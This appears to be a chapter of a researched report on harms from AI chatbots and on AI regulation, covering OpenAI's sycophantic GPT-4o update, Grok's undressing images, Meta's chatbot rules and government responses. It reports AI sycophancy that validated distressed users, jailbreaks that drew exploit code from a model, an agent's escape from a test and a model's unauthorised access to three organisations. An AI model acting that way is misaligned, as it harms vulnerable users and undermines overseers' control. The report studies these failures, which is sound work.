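Outside evaluators can examine a company's unreleased models only as far as the company allows, but anyone can use a released product, so faults in products are much better documented publicly. In 2025 and early 2026, harmful behaviour reached users of ChatGPT, Grok and Meta's chatbots in different ways. OpenAI missed a fault it had no test for, xAI released a feature with weak safeguards, and Meta approved written rules that let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

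### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Over the weekend, users complained that it flattered them absurdly. When one jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying answers. One user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking up. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

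OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement issued that week, attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, is far more detailed. It is unusually candid for a company's account of its own mistake, though OpenAI presumably knew that lawyers and regulators might read it.

Post-training shapes much of a chatbot's manner. OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses and scores them on several "reward signals", such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. It then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model's behaviour therefore depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

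The April update combined several changes, including more recent data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

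An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer about the cereal café scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If its share drops to 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody at the company wants that.

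Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The combined version then went through several checks:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block the launch, mostly covered people who set out to misuse the model. OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health.
- In a small trial, known as an A/B test, some users got the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. They seemed to like it.
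- Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour spent time talking to it, and some of them said that it felt "slightly off".

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models prohibited it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not part of the release process. Even the tests for deception and made-up facts mostly tracked progress and did not block launches.

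The trial was also badly suited to catching flattery. Training had gone wrong by giving users what they liked, and the trial tested whether users liked the result. A flattering model was therefore likely to pass, though the trial could have caught one that was rude or slow.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the unease of a few experienced testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Nobody outside the company had to approve the release, so only OpenAI's own managers could have stopped it. According to Georgetown Law, it was still unclear in July 2025 who had authorised it.

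OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched the results for two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. As a quick repair, the company changed the model's system prompt late that night, the standing instructions that guide its behaviour in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company's tests had missed the problem. The public found it in a weekend, mainly because the model's flattery was so silly that people posted it online, and subtler flattery might have lasted much longer.

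OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. Under that rule, it would probably have held back the April update. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small ones. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

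### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated the same update for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The article is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. Their account broadly matches the company's. Staff called the new version HH, users in the trial preferred it, and OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off. But the two accounts differ on three points that affect how bad the decision looks.

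Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves and the formal test results mentioned only a strange tone. OpenAI does admit to having discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but a warning that a model seems "slightly off" is much easier to overrule than a warning that it flatters people.

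The accounts also describe the good results differently. OpenAI says that users who tried the model gave positive signals, and that its trials measure usage patterns, among other things. Four employees said more specifically that people who had HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT every day. The return rate had by then become an important measure of success at the company. If return visits decided the matter, OpenAI was partly choosing a model that brought people back over one that its own specialists trusted.

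OpenAI says it went back to a version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, called GG, dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

This last difference may matter most. HH lasted about four days, but GPT-4o remained the default model until August. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had discussed suicide with the chatbot for weeks, died on 11 April. HH came out two weeks later, so it can't explain his death. If sycophancy contributed to it, the model involved was a version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH.

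OpenAI had received some warning by then. In March, Altman and other leaders got many strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. OpenAI could measure daily visits precisely but had no comparable measure of how many users were in serious distress.

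### Whether OpenAI was neglectful

OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test looks like neglect, because tests were available and running one was probably worth the effort. OpenAI knew about the danger, since its own rules forbade sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of test questions. Employees told the Times that OpenAI was already working on its own tests.

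Testing and delaying the update would probably have cost little relative to the number of people at risk. Suppose that running a test and waiting two weeks would have cost OpenAI $5 million. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the precaution would have been worth it if it prevented an average of one cent's worth of harm per user. A company can't test for every conceivable fault, but it can reasonably start with those its own rules name.

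The decision to launch is harder to judge. By OpenAI's account, managers had good test results and a vague complaint, and a careful manager might have made the same mistake. The decision looks much more like neglect if the managers knew that their specialists considered HH sycophantic, but it is unclear from the public record whether they knew. In the company's favour, it withdrew the update quickly and explained at some length what had gone wrong.

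Keeping GG might be the most serious failure of the three, but there is too little evidence to tell. OpenAI has not published scores showing how much more sycophantic GG was than earlier versions, or what users would have lost if the company had restored one of them. It is also unclear how many of the 50 crises would have happened with a less flattering chatbot.

OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody foresaw the general danger. The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020, when another company was using OpenAI's technology to make chatbot companions, she tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

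### A small share of 800 million people

A fault that affects very few users can still affect a great many people if the product is large enough. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in any one week, about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users write something that contains "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society did the multiplication:

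0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

This is an estimate of how many users were in distress, not of harm caused by ChatGPT. Suicidal thoughts were common before chatbots existed, and any service with 800 million users will have many users who have them. Some of the 1.2 million probably got useful help, and others may have got a bad answer that changed nothing.

Estimating the harm also requires knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly, and how often a bad response leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. If it handled 99 percent of these users well, it would still fail 12,000 people a week. Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary maker of a homework chatbot, has 10,000 users. At the same rates, 15 of them would be in this kind of distress each week, and the company would fail one about every seven weeks. Its managers could easily mistake that for bad luck, but OpenAI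 has no such excuse because at its size these failures are practically certain to happen every day.

OpenAI doesn't publish the failure rate needed for this calculation. It estimates that an update to GPT-5, the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, reduced undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent in real use, but it doesn't say how common they were before. OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. The model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent before the update. Experts who rated the answers agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

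Even the 0.15 percent figure is uncertain, because when a condition is rare, a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 0.1 percent of 800 million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 90 percent of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would correctly flag 720,000 people and wrongly flag about 799,000. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

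A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came somewhat closer to measuring effects. It combined survey answers from more than 4,000 users with a month-long experiment on 981 people, and found that those who used ChatGPT most tended to have the worst mental and social outcomes. The MIT Media Lab cautions that these correlations are not causal. Loneliness, for example, might lead to heavy use rather than result from it.

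### What the lawsuits allege and what courts have decided

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son towards suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also say that OpenAI had technology to cut off requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, it is a strong point for them, because OpenAI already had the precaution available.

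OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The referrals show that a safeguard existed and often worked as designed, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger and the conversation still continued. The company had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

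Many others have sued since. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion describing eight of the early suits, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Other plaintiffs say the chatbot fed their delusions. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced another suit over the death of a 15-year-old.

The families of people shot at Florida State University have a harder case because a gunman, not the chatbot, directly harmed the victims. OpenAI argues that it isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. It also says that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept that, people could not sue under the rules for defective products, which often don't require proof of negligence. They could still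 try to prove negligence. A widow in the same litigation has also had to argue that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company.

Courts have so far mostly decided where and how these cases should proceed. In February 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them in San Francisco. In April, a federal judge refused to halt a suit brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that a similar case in state court should come first, but the judge found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, 2026). Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT had hurt anyone. In early 2026, the court in the Raine case had not yet settled whether OpenAI owed the boy a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death, according to the legal site Mondaq.

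In April 2026 a woman said that ChatGPT was feeding her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helping him harass her. To protect her, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the order was an emergency measure, not a finding of fault.

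On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It alleges that the company and Altman suppressed internal safety warnings and knowingly sold a dangerous product to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The state wants damages and an end to those practices. Its prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading the Florida State gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. In September, a federal judge sent the civil suit back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

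Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Quoting a public statement is fair, but it also penalises candour. Another company that has to explain a bad release might reasonably decide to disclose less.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. The states say that ChatGPT has encouraged paranoia, given dangerous medical advice and helped people to plan violence, and that its sycophancy is a way of making users dependent. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints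 contain long identical passages, so the suits should not be counted as independent investigations.

Consumer protection law gives the states an easier route than the families have. The states don't need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death if they can prove that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. In New Mexico, the same approach won a jury verdict against Meta over its social media platforms, and the total has since reached $942 million, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But a ruling that OpenAI deceived people would not by itself establish that it neglected a precaution, because even a careful company can exaggerate its product's safety.

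OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections". *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that the company told the Associated Press that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. This is not very reassuring, because the teenagers in the lawsuits presumably used ChatGPT far more than that.

Politics may affect who sues. Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general. Texas sued nine days later, and Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, is backing the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). But a politically convenient lawsuit can still have merit, and New York is also leading an investigation of OpenAI by 42 states, which can't all have the same political motive.

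The timing of OpenAI's safety changes suggests that the lawsuits have had some effect, although no court has ordered the changes. On the day the Raines sued, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. A week later it said it had begun sending some conversations with distressed users to a more careful model and would strengthen protections for teenagers (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). By late October it had added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It introduced a separate ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, after Florida's suit.

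However, some of this work began before any lawsuit. OpenAI's head of safety systems had described plans to protect vulnerable users in June 2025, and GPT-5, which flattered people less, came out shortly before the Raines went to court. Some customers pushed against this change, complaining that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for them. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026, many of its remaining daily users protested. Fortune (2026) estimated that roughly 100,000 people were still using it every day.

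### Grok's pictures of real people

In late December 2025, xAI made it easy for users of the social network X to have its chatbot, Grok, alter photographs that other people had posted there. Users soon asked Grok to undress women or put them in tiny bikinis, and it posted the resulting pictures publicly, including some of children.

xAI had good reason to expect this. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge, a technology news site, had found that Grok's video generator produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. Three months before that, Congress had made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Apps that undress people in photographs were already notorious. Unlike sycophancy in a chatbot, which can be hard to define, a picture of a real woman whose clothes a computer has removed is fairly easy to recognise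 as a problem.

Only xAI could have stopped the feature before release, because it didn't need a regulator's permission and the women in the photographs had no say. People noticed the harm almost immediately because the pictures appeared in public replies, often where the victim could see them. ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, are private, so families sometimes learned about them only after a death.

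Regulators responded within weeks. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one later that month. The Arizona Attorney General's Office, which sued OpenAI in October, also opened an investigation and asked victims to come forward. Fortune (2026) reported that European regulators were also looking into antisemitic content from Grok. These investigations don't establish that xAI broke the law. But the authorities reacted much faster than any did to the ChatGPT update, probably because the evidence was public and existing laws already covered it.

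xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of pictures but also meant that people had to pay for the ability to make them. In mid-January it said that it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, for everyone.

By the definition used for OpenAI, this is a clearer case of neglect. The danger was widely known. xAI announced a block within weeks of the outcry, so it could presumably have built one before the launch. The company had little to lose from a block beyond some users' amusement, and the people harmed had never agreed to use the product. The public record doesn't show what xAI tested beforehand, or whether anyone there objected. Those details would help decide which managers to blame, but they matter much less to whether the company was neglectful, since it either failed to look for an obvious fault or found one and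 released the feature anyway.

### Meta's written rules and Character.AI

In August 2025, Reuters reported on more than 200 pages of internal standards for staff and contractors on what Meta's chatbots could say. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

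A better test would not have prevented this, because testers compare a model's behaviour with the company's rules, and a chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old could have passed. The people who approved the rules could have stopped it, since the text they approved contained the sentence that allowed it. They also had outside warnings, including an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users who said they were minors.

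Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, which is hard to reconcile with so many departments having approved them. The document described the answers as acceptable but not necessarily ideal.

A US senator opened an inquiry, and 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer law, demanded information from seven companies that offered chatbots as companions, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI. Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In January 2026 it announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states,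 for up to $18 billion, was about social media and did not cover chatbots.

Meta only had to delete a few sentences and train its chatbots accordingly, so it would be hard to argue that the precaution was too burdensome. Approving the rules was therefore neglect even if the risk to each child was small. How much harm followed is much less clear, because the document shows what Meta allowed but not how often its chatbots spoke to children this way or what happened to those children.

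The Character.AI case has an identified victim but no comparable document. The company lets people talk to invented characters, and teenagers formed strong attachments to some of them. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Google says it did not create, design or manage the app. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reported that a federal judge allowed the suit to go ahead in May 2025. The judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and left open whether the chatbot counted as a product. The parties settled before the court decided the case.

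Kentucky then sued Character.AI in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Since November 2025, the company had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

That ban was a more expensive precaution than Meta's, because conversation with characters is what Character.AI sells. The ban shows that the company could operate without its youngest customers, but not that it should have known to exclude them before Garcia's son died in February 2024. Judging that would require records of what its staff had observed about teenagers' attachment to the characters and what they told their managers. A trial might have made those records public, but the parties settled first.

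## What governments have done, and whether it changed company conduct

Most lawsuits begin after a product has hurt someone, but governments have also tried to act earlier by testing models before release, requiring developers to explain how they manage risks and, in June 2026, forcing two finished models off the market. Governments' attention to safety can be judged by the same signs as companies' (words, spending, binding commitments and sacrifices), but these signs often conflict. The Trump administration talks about AI safety much less than its predecessor did, but it has interfered far more with releases. The European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules and has only begun to use them.

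### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied mainly to the government itself. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, notes this and lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and labour disruption among the order's wide range of concerns. The order's main requirement for developers concerned catastrophic risk. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any publicly known model had used, had to tell the government about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of red-teaming, but officials could not stop a release.

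The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun to collect the reports. The Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made them regular, but hadn't finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes the order's requirements for companies as small compared with what Trump has since put together.

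Trump's own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), is almost entirely about hacking. It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", then sets up a way for officials to see powerful models early. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners get the model before the public so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

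Developers don't have to take part, and the order expressly rules out any licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Agencies also have to carry out the order with the funds they already have. By the first three signs, the order shows moderate attention to one danger and very little to others. Nothing in the order would help officials find out whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, or whether its developer could lose control of it, though the American institute tests for some of this under separate voluntary agreements.

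### Two Anthropic models off the market

Ten days later, on the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further and sent Anthropic a letter restricting two of its models. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and had given a small group of organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defending computer systems. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

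The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on older and weaker models, all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had already complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

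Learned Hand's test helps to show what the two sides disagreed about. Taking a model off the market prevents only the harm that the model adds. If *p*₁ is the probability of a serious attack with Fable available, and *p*₀ the probability without it, the suspension was worth its burden only if

*B* < (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L*

If attackers could get the same help from other companies' models, the suspension barely changed the chance of an attack, and so achieved very little however bad an attack would have been. But officials may have feared that one way around the filters would lead to others, giving attackers fuller use of a model that, by Anthropic's own account, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic also gave the only detailed account of the evidence, and it had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor.

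The way the government reached its decision doesn't inspire much confidence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the department probably relied on a 2018 law that lets it privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used such letters to control sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. A year earlier, the department had said it would scrap a Biden-era export rule for AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

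On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Both models were available again on 1 July. Anthropic also said that government testers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see what the public gained from 19 days without the model.

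The episode is still strong evidence that the administration takes hacking seriously, because an administration that wanted America to dominate AI switched off a leading American product around the world. But its motives are in doubt. Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out, partly because the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" in February, during their dispute over military use of Claude. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, also mentions a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which added to the suspicion.

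OpenAI's experience makes it less likely that the government was acting purely on a grudge. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now in effect licenses the most advanced models. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank more sympathetic to the administration's aims, reached much the same conclusion in June. An October analysis by Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* agrees, but Conner also wrote the Center's article, so this is not an independent opinion.

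### What the US government won't disclose

The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by 1 August. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the administration would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the government also hasn't disclosed the participating companies or the framework's legal basis.

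In late October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

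There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and criminals would learn which abilities the government worries about. These reasons don't apply to the framework's legal basis, which an attacker couldn't use, and they probably don't apply to the rules on who gets a model early. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives his own party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, but not the other party's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the current arrangement the public might not find out if it did.

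### California and New York

While Washington relied on voluntary schemes and private letters, California passed a law. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Biden's order. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within a day if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

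New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Its main duties take effect in January 2027. Neither law lets officials block a release or does much about the flattery and bad medical advice described in the lawsuits against OpenAI.

California's law binds a company to rules the company writes itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework called for. OpenAI denied it and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness in this kind of law, because a developer can reduce its legal risk by making its framework vaguer. The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation. A developer that earned $50 million by skipping a two-week delay could pay the maximum fine for several violations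 and still keep most of the money.

### The European Union

The EU can impose much larger fines. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission about them, then assess and reduce their "systemic risks". Most of these developers have signed a code of practice that lists these risks as weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, the office can now demand information, examine a model, require precautions, order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $30 billion in sales, the maximum fine is $900 million. The company that would gain $50 million by skipping a delay now has a reason not to if it sees more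 than about a 6 percent chance of the full fine.

The Act has also banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring, since February 2025, and has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or looking at a deepfake since August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, six days before most of them were due to start. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for AI used in fields such as hiring, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay gives businesses time to adapt to technical standards that are still unfinished. The same amendments softened a duty to train staff, so companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not ensure that it is sufficient.

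The EU therefore kept to its timetable for rules on catastrophic risk but delayed many of its rules on product harm and discrimination. Someone rejected by a biased hiring program in early 2027 may still be able to sue under older laws, but the company that sold the program will not yet have had to meet the Act's testing requirements. The one clear exception is the Act's ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Politicians added this ban in the months after Grok's pictures caused an outcry, which shows that governments can write rules quickly when the harm is visible enough.

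Enforcement has started cautiously. For the first year, the AI Office discussed safety practices with developers in "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to make them. In October a senior commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links them to the escape of OpenAI's agent and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

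Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act regulates models that a company puts on the European market, while OpenAI's agent escaped from a test. If the Act doesn't cover such escapes, it misses some of the dangers that worry experts most, because they arise before a model is on sale. Even if the Act applies, a fine is some way off, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond, under procedural rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website. The Commission had not announced any fines for developers of general-purpose models by early December.

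### Britain and China

Britain has some of the best government AI testers, but no law for them to enforce. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks rather than bias or freedom of speech. In 2024 ministers promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed them. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release. Other British laws still apply to AI products, including the one Ofcom is using to investigate X.

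The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says its testers found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. They also found large improvements. For biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. This is good evidence that some companies' safeguards got better, though it doesn't show how much the institute contributed.

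China goes much further than Britain in controlling what reaches the public. Its 2023 measures require companies offering generative AI to people in mainland China to use lawfully obtained training data, protect users' privacy, prevent discrimination, label AI-generated images and video, and remove illegal content. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register with the authorities, who had registered 346 of them by the end of March 2025. The accompanying technical standard requires companies to test their models on a set of questions the models should refuse, and a model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It must also answer nearly all of a second set of questions, so a company can't pass by building a model that refuses everything.

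This is close to a legally binding test that can block a launch, which the other three governments don't have in law. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says that the Chinese government "holds veto power" over the AI products its citizens can use, and warns that the US government could end up with the same power. The institute is arguing against government approval of models, but its description of China is fair. However, many of the answers that Chinese regulators want blocked are politically sensitive, such as criticism of the socialist system, and blocking those doesn't make a chatbot safer for a suicidal teenager. The measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally, even though a developer might first lose control of a model during internal use.

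The table compares the main measures. "Use so far" means publicly known use by early December 2026.

| Measure | Main risks | Can officials stop a release? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Weapons, hacking, discrimination, jobs | No | Some reports in 2024, then revoked |
| US order of June 2026 | Hacking | Not under the order itself | Unclear, because the framework is secret |
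| US export controls | Hacking | Yes, in effect | Two Anthropic models, for 19 days |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | No | Developers have published frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | No | Main duties start in 2027 |
| EU rules for advanced models | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Yes | Requests for information |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Discrimination, unsafe products | Yes | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
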